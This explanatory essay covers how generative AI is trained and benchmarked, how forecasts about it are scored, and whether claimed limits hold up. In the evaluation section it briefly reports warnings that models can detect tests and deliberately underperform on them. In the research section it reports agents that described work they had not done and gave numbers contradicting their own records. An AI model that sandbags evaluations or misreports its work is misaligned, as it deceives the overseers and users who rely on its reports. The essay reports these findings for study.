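# Generative AI's power to help and to harm, and why its limits are hard to forecast

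## Generative models, capabilities and forecasts

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is the branch of AI that deals with generative models, which learn from large amounts of data to produce new text, code, images, molecules or other output. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. Other generative models make video, control robots or predict the shapes of proteins. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

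Most argument about generative models is about what they will be able to do, and by when, and whether that will help or harm people. Harm is hard to judge without some view on ability, because the same ability can often be used for both, a property known as dual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that write working code, which also help people create malware.

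### How developers make a generative model

A generative model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by changing them a little at a time to improve the output.

Most of the work is pre-training. Developers collect and filter a huge amount of text (or images, or audio) and train the network to predict the next piece or fill in a missing one. For text, the piece is a token, usually a bit smaller than a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have been slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands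 of specialised chips.

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error with a number called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. Researchers often quote it as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate the pretraining loss to the computing power, data and model size used in training.

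The United Nations panel explains that predicting the next token can lead to useful abilities because language has regularities at many levels, from grammar to patterns of reasoning and traces of what people want, and a model has to learn them to predict well. The panel also uses this account to explain the familiar problem of models writing fluent but false sentences. A model learns ways of transforming sentences, and far more of these keep a sentence fluent than keep it true. For example, replacing one person's name with another's in a biography leaves the grammar intact but may make the facts wrong.

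After pre-training, developers train the model further, usually starting with examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. This training turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes code when asked and declines some requests.

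Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly affect a model's capabilities, but pretraining loss does not measure this effect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his article, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on the index (137 against 149).

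The model is only one component of the system people use. Developers add software around it, known as scaffolding, which gives it a web browser, a memory or the means to run programs. With enough scaffolding it becomes an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Developers can also give a model more computing time for each answer, so that it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test of one model, s1, in which extra computing time substantially improved results on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions without any change to the model's weights. A model's capabilities can therefore be assessed only for a given set of tools and a given computing budget.

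### Capabilities, scores and ordinary use

A capability is something a system can do when given suitable instructions, tools and computing time, even if nobody has yet got it to do so. For example, earlier language models were bad at adding large numbers, but did far better once people prompted them to work step by step. By this definition, the models had the capability before anyone found the prompt.

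Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, but it can overstate or understate it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats the score as a noisy aggregate over dissimilar items and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. On this view, a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the question may have been ambiguous, the model may have produced an unlucky output, or the marking software may have misread a correct reply.

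An average score can also hide when a system is likely to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5% overall. One gets steadily worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog thickens, and two fail in patterns that are hard to discern. A passenger who knows the route and the weather could tell when the first two would be safe to use, but not the last two. Real models are uneven in a similar way. Researchers call them "jagged" because they solve hard problems but fail at tasks like counting the objects in a picture.

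Test scores can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, since the model may be repeating answers from memory. Scores also stop being informative once most leading models score near the top, which is called saturation.

Systems often do better in controlled tests than in real work, where instructions are incomplete and a pop-up advertisement can derail a whole task. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap". Everyday use can also understate what a system can do, because most users never ask for anything near the limit of its ability and safeguards block some of the requests that come close. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the United Nations panel warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not it was instructed to.

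One success on a problem that was not in the training data is strong evidence that a system can do something, but a system that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more computing time. That is why Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task.

### What a forecast is and how to score one

A forecast needs to specify what will happen, by when, how likely it is, and how to check later whether it happened. The claim that "AI will transform science" meets none of these requirements.

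Forecasters state their uncertainty in several forms, the simplest of which is a probability. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

Another form is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% by 2027 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Someone with a median of 2035 may still think there is a 15% chance of the event happening within two years, so it is a mistake to read a median date as a prediction that the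 event will happen then, as people often do. An interval shows this spread. For example, an 80% interval from 2028 to 2045 leaves a 10% chance for earlier dates and 10% for later ones or never.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes between forecasting AI progress by extending past trends and forecasting it by reasoning from basic facts, such as how much computation the human brain uses. He thinks trends work better for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, and are poor guides to tasks it cannot do at all. As a warning, he points to a 2016 table of AI's abilities in the *Harvard Business Review* that omitted programming, mathematics and image generation.

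His own estimate shows how a forecast of the second kind works. He supposes that evolution needed at most 10^45 basic arithmetic operations to discover the brain's learning algorithm, and that people have so far used perhaps 10^30 in searching for a comparable one. He spreads his uncertainty about the amount required evenly over the fifteen factors of ten in between. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it covers three of the fifteen, or 20%. He halves this in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argues that other considerations push it significantly higher. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on spreading the uncertainty evenly, which the evidence doesn't require.

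The standard way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. In the pilot study above, the specialists' 20% forecast would score 0.64 if the acceleration came and 0.04 if it did not, while the superforecasters' 8% forecast would score 0.85 if it came and 0.006 if it did not.

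Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe, because doing so minimizes their expected score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0% raises the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% raises it to 0.13. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

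Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 10% likely, about one in ten should happen. A single score of 0.81 therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes get one. Judging calibration takes a long record. Good forecasters also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that fifty of a hundred events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 90% for fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 5 happen. She is equally well calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.09 because she can tell which events are more likely.

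### Where AI stands in December 2026

Scores on hard tests have climbed fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the United Nations panel found that the best models answered about 95% correctly by spring 2026, up from 36% in 2023. The best result on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88%, though the two figures may cover different difficulty tiers of the benchmark. The newer score is already far above the 55% that the experts had given even odds for 2027. The panel still listed reliability, factual accuracy, work with physical systems and long multi-step projects as weak points.

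The pace of AI development seems to have risen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. In November METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of this effect at Anthropic. Its main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one reading.

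AI is advancing so quickly that lists of what it cannot do soon go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

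Whether this discovery helps or harms depends on what other models can do, and how soon. If only a few closely guarded models can find such flaws for the next two years, defenders will have time to act on the early warning. If a model that anyone can download can find them by the spring, attackers may have working methods while many banks and hospitals still rely on the old schemes. Defenders would also benefit if models became good enough at rewriting old software to speed up the replacement of those schemes. The two companies have withheld their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries. This is sensible for security, but it gives everyone else little basis for judging how far behind the next model is.

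## What it means to say AI has a limit

People who say "AI cannot do X" can mean four different things. They may mean that a theorem rules it out for a precisely defined class of models. They may think that one training method or design will never be able to do X. They may expect a resource such as text, chips, electricity or money to run out first. Or they may mean only that no system has done it yet. Each claim takes different evidence to refute, and many arguments about AI's future go wrong because they establish one claim and conclude another.

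The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini has seen several supposed limits fail, including one he believed in. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he admits that around 2021 he thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next token could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance exactly what it is, and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. It is hard to write down a limit that exactly without first deciding which of the four claims one is making.

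### Theorems about a class of models

A theorem gives certainty, but only about things that meet its assumptions. Suppose a model must write an answer of T tokens, each token is right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^T, which shrinks fast as answers get longer. Lawsen (2025) calculates this chance for 10,000 tokens in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right has less than a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and one that gets 99.9% right has less than a 0.005% chance.

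Some researchers have presented this as a fundamental limit on language models. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If the 99.9% model corrected 99 of every 100 errors, its effective error rate would fall to one token in 100,000, and its chance of a perfect answer would rise to about 90%.

A similar argument shows that some false statements are unavoidable. If a model always names a date when asked for the birthdays of a thousand people, and none of those birthdays appear in its training data, it will be right about three times and wrong about 997 times, however large it is. This result holds only if the model must answer and must do so from memory, so it doesn't apply to a model that can reply "I don't know" or look the dates up.

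Carlini discusses a third argument of this type, about computational depth. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. This limits what it can answer in one token. But when a model writes out intermediate steps, each new token adds another pass through the layers, so the model can work through much longer problems.

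Only an error in the proof can refute a theorem, but experiments often refute the further claim that the theorem covers the AI systems people actually use, which have tools, memory and the chance to check their work. Carlini points out that physics explains why neither a tall tower nor a hot air balloon will ever reach the moon, but he knows of no comparable law for language models.

### Limits of one method

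In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the best-known recent argument that a training method had reached its limit. They tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

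In "The Illusion of Thinking", ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, although they then only had to carry it out. The paper concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

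Lawsen's reply made three objections. First, the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' maximum output, and some models had stopped early and written that they were doing so to save space. Second, the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and three seats, that puzzle has no solution. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

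Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible river puzzles and the longest Hanoi ones but defended their main result. With ten disks, models usually made their first mistake within about 100 moves, long before they reached the output limit. The team was right on this point, since by Lawsen's own estimate the limit would stop models at 12 or 13 disks, and most failed before nine. On the use of programs, the team replied that it wanted to test reasoning rather than tool use.

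The collapse was real, but a steady rate of small errors could have produced it without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. In one of the team's follow-up tests, the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, so if every move is equally likely to be right, an 18.2% success rate implies that the model got about 99.3% of its moves right. Nine disks take 511 moves. At the same accuracy per move, the model would solve about 3% of those puzzles, and in 25 attempts (the usual number in the study) it would have a better than 40% chance of solving none.

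Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in the river puzzle, so slips do not explain every failure. The team suspected that the model had seen few examples of the harder river puzzles in training.

To refute a claim about a method's limit, someone has to exceed the supposed limit using the same method. For the Apple result, a reasoning model would have to solve much larger puzzles without tools. A program that solves the puzzle doesn't refute the claim, but it does show why we can infer little from the claim about what AI systems can do, since almost anyone who needed a 15-disk solution would be happy with the program.

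A task that is impossible for one AI method may be possible for another. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 study of jobs and computers by the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They wrote that what a computer can do depends on a programmer's ability to write procedures for every contingency. This was reasonable for hand-written software, but it did not apply to neural networks, which are trained without such procedures.

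A limit on one method can hold even while AI gets past it with another. In 2019 François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of a grid being transformed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that models with only pre-training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Those who said that pre-training alone would not be enough were right. But in late 2024 OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to make real progress on the puzzles, because they used extra computing time to reason about each one.

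### Ceilings on resources

A forecast of when training text will run out compares the amount of usable text people have written with the amount the largest training run uses. Suppose the stock is 30 times what today's largest run uses, and runs triple in size every year. The text then lasts about three years. If the stock turns out to be ten times bigger, it lasts only about two years longer. The date therefore depends much less on how much text there is than on how fast runs grow and on the assumption that better models will always need more new human text.

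That assumption looked safer in 2024 than it does now. Writing in March 2025, Carlini recalls that about six months earlier, people were saying that language models had reached a plateau and nothing better than GPT-4 would come. He saw some later evidence for their view. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest planned model, which it had said would probably come out in late 2024.

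But developers had found another way to improve models. To make DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company gave an existing model many hard problems and reinforced whatever it had done when it got the answer right. The model's own checked answers became training material that no person had to write. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also relied on reinforcement learning, and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the composite index mentioned earlier. The people who saw a wall had noticed a real decline in the returns from larger pre-training runs, but they were mistaken to expect progress to stop as well.

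To refute a claim that a scarce resource will limit AI, someone has to find more of the resource or do the same work with less of it. Progress can continue even when one input runs short. Carlini gives the example of vacuum tubes. Nobody could have packed a million of them into a square inch, but engineers replaced them with transistors.

People do not always find substitutes, though, and money is the hardest resource to replace. Carlini's other example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Anyone extending that trend would have expected bases on the moon, but the share halved within five more years and never recovered.

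By one estimate, the most expensive language-model training run of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions. Another thousandfold increase would bring a single run to tens of billions. Investors might fund that if the models earn enough, but they will not fund a thousandfold increase every five years indefinitely. There is certainly a financial limit, but nobody can show in advance how capable the models will be when developers reach it.

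### What no system has done yet

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

The score measures how efficiently a system learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

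In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of any frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). A system would score about 0.3% if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and took five times as many actions as the human baseline, so a score of 0.5% does not mean that Claude solved one game in 200. Still, the leading models can't have got much further than the opening levels.

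Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The run cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% when run with OpenAI's own software around it, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

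A single success refutes the claim that no system has done something. It is a mistake, though, to treat the lack of a success as evidence of a deep obstacle. The March 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that every type of AI system did 2.5 to 3 times worse on the second generation of the grid puzzles than on the first, and cited this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining simple rules into complex ones.

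The second-generation puzzles had been hard. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on them, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winner of that year's prize competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the competition passed 85% in December 2026, and that the winner scored 91.25% with software that runs offline and that anyone can inspect. The survey's figures were accurate in March, but they reflected the methods of the time, and better ones existed nine months later.

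The gap between 70.3% and 100% raises the question of which system the claim was about. In March, ARC Prize held that scores should reflect a model's general intelligence, without help from software people had designed for these particular games. It had good reason to be strict, because when researchers wrapped Opus 4.6 in specially built software, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

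Some of what helps is much more general, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. On one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the two settings on. An agent doing office work would need this kind of memory too, so it seems fair to count it as part of what the system can do. The adapted score shows that AI can learn these games, though the standard score is better for comparing models.

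### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the strongest current case for lasting limits in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept all of this progress and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as winning a game or making a program pass its tests, and open-ended tasks, such as deciding which research question deserves a year's work.

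A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. If software can supply the score, a model can practise millions of times at little cost, but practice is slow and expensive if only an expert can judge the result and needs a week to do it. The ARC Prize Foundation argued similarly in March that reasoning models could automate work where they had enough background knowledge and an exact measure of correctness, but struggled elsewhere. AI's recent proofs of open problems in mathematics fit the pattern, because people and software can check a proof.

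Kapoor and colleagues cite their own experiment as evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

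The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never changed course after that. Other AI systems reviewed the work at the agents' request and found many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

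Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some critics also blamed the software around the model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a *Nature* report, includes one expert's view that tighter controls would fix part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures occurred again.

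Larger studies have found similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at American national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

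Current agents are bad at open-ended research, but it is less clear that the lack of an automatic check is the reason. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published. The task had a numerical score, yet the better model achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match it. This suggests that a shortage of checkable goals is not the whole problem, and that long projects with slow, noisy experiments are difficult in themselves.

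AI also seems able to do some work that takes judgement and that no program can mark right or wrong, such as designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, though they mostly failed to choose better questions. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises a much larger experiment with a similar result, in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. Raters who did not know which studies came from AI scored the AI studies above recent human papers for rigour, but below them for novelty and significance.

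Researchers can also make more tasks checkable. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. When the leading models judged the same ideas, they agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a much smaller model, further trained on the scientists' ratings, outperformed the leading models by up to 27% and judged about as consistently as human peer reviewers do. If developers can pay to turn expert taste into a training score, this limit of method also depends partly on funding. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly predicted that investment would determine which fields AI automates next.

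This makes the word "growing" hard to defend for now. Performance on checkable tasks has clearly risen sharply. To know whether open-ended work is falling further behind, researchers need to repeat the same open-ended test on successive models, which Kirgis and colleagues have only just begun to do. Owen and Bye got poor results, but they call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, while failing 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. The claim of a lasting gap would be in serious doubt if new agents took on a dozen unpublished research questions and the original authors accepted most of the resulting papers.

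### Continual learning and data efficiency

Another argument for lasting limits concerns how models learn. A new employee gets better at a job for months or years, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, however many times it does a task. Researchers say such models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Models also need far more examples than people do. AlphaStar, which learned to play the computer game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of non-stop play at ten minutes a game.

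Erdil estimates that a person reaches the age of 30 on about 10^24 basic operations of brain activity, and on no more data than one life provides. The largest training runs passed that amount of computation around 2023. If he is roughly right, developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match human learning, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Data efficiency would then be a limit of present methods, since the brain proves that a better method exists, but we can't tell from the brain how long people, or AI systems, will take to find one.

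The ARC-AGI-3 results have already made part of the argument outdated. The benchmark is designed to test how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive but doubts that it will carry over to open-ended real-world work.

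His doubt is reasonable, because the benchmark counts only actions in the game, not the enormous amount of training that came before. Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, so a model can keep everything it has learned in its notes. Notes may be enough for longer work too, but the agents in the six-day research experiment drifted from their instructions even though they could reread them at any time. A convincing test would be to keep one system in the same job for six months and measure whether it improves as much as a new colleague does.

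## Why steady improvement in training does not show which abilities will appear

Before a large training run begins, a developer can predict the model's final average error fairly closely. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic called this combination paradoxical and argued that both the predictability and the unpredictability matter.

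If a company can calculate how much a bigger budget will lower a model's error, and lower error has usually gone with better performance, even a very expensive training run looks like a reasonable investment. But the company still doesn't know exactly which abilities the model will have, and neither does anyone who has to prepare for them.

### The scaling law

A simple scaling law has the form

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

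L is the loss on text the model did not see in training. C is the computing power used in training, counted in basic arithmetic operations. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the positive constants a and b to the results of smaller runs. The constant a sets how much of the loss training can remove, and b sets how fast that part shrinks.

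For an ordinary language model, C is roughly six times the number of parameters (or weights) times the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens takes about 10^23 operations to train.

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the reducible error, a·C^(−b), by 10^(−b). If b is 0.05, an illustrative value, the reducible error falls by about 11%. Another factor of ten removes 11% of what is left, for a total reduction of about 21%. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. With any exponent that small, a developer has to multiply its computing power to get a noticeable improvement.

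*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces these scaling laws to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. In 2022 another team showed that developers get the most from a given amount of computing power if they increase model size and data together. With too little of either, progress slows. When developers keep the two in balance, the laws fit the results closely. Ganguli and colleagues reported only tiny deviations across several factors of ten, and cited similar laws for images, video and mathematics.

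### Abilities that appear suddenly

A language model can attempt any task that can be phrased as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of a translation request written as an unfinished sentence, "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". Each such task makes up a tiny part of the text over which researchers average the loss, so a model can learn one without visibly changing the average.

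Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses those digits at random has a loss of 2.3 on them, and a model that always gets them right has a loss close to zero. Learning arithmetic would then lower the overall loss by about 0.000023, which is too small to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

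A clear example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. All the models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

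Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" for such cases. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones show it, and the trend in the smaller models' scores did not predict it.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that the scoring rule could be causing the jumps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) summarises their point that an abrupt jump can become a smooth and predictable improvement under a different measure of performance.

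For example, suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces a sharp rise in the task score.

GPT-3's addition scores fit this account fairly well. If the answer has three digits and the model's errors on them are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on each digit. That improvement is still large, but much more gradual. Small tests can also hide early progress. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions.

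Even so, the jump matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A model that botches nine out of ten bookings is useless, but it may be worth paying for once it gets most of them right. The objection is about forecasting. People who had tracked accuracy on single steps might have seen the change coming, but only if they had known beforehand which steps the task involved and how to score them.

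Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units like the degree Celsius, which always stands for the same difference in temperature. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% per step is a gain of 9 points per step but 55 points on the whole task, and neither is the true size of the improvement.

Some jumps remain even when an ability is measured on a continuous scale. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* follows a model with 410 million parameters as it learns a copying task. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose abruptly to about 0.6. Larger models were more likely to learn the task and on average learned it earlier, but size did not determine exactly when a model would learn it.

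Windows on Theory describes another case, called grokking, in which a network learning a kind of division answered its training examples correctly long before its accuracy on new ones suddenly rose. These cases show that the scoring rule does not cause every sudden jump. But they involve small networks doing artificial tasks, so they can't show how often sudden learning explains a jump in a frontier model.

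### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A later study with the same lead author found that harsh scoring is only part of the problem, so a gentler score does not solve it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known multiple-choice tests. At each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a test score, they checked how well the result still tracked the computing power used in training.

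The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything in its vocabulary. On a set of school science questions, the correlation between this logarithm and computing power was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm back into a probability does not change how the models rank.

The next stage keeps only the options listed in the question and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this stage, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The final stage takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and scores it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, which weakens the correlation further.

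Wrong answers cause the damage. Here is an invented question with four options, answered by a small model and a larger one:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct answer's share among the four | 50% | 40% |
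| Score | 1 | 0 |

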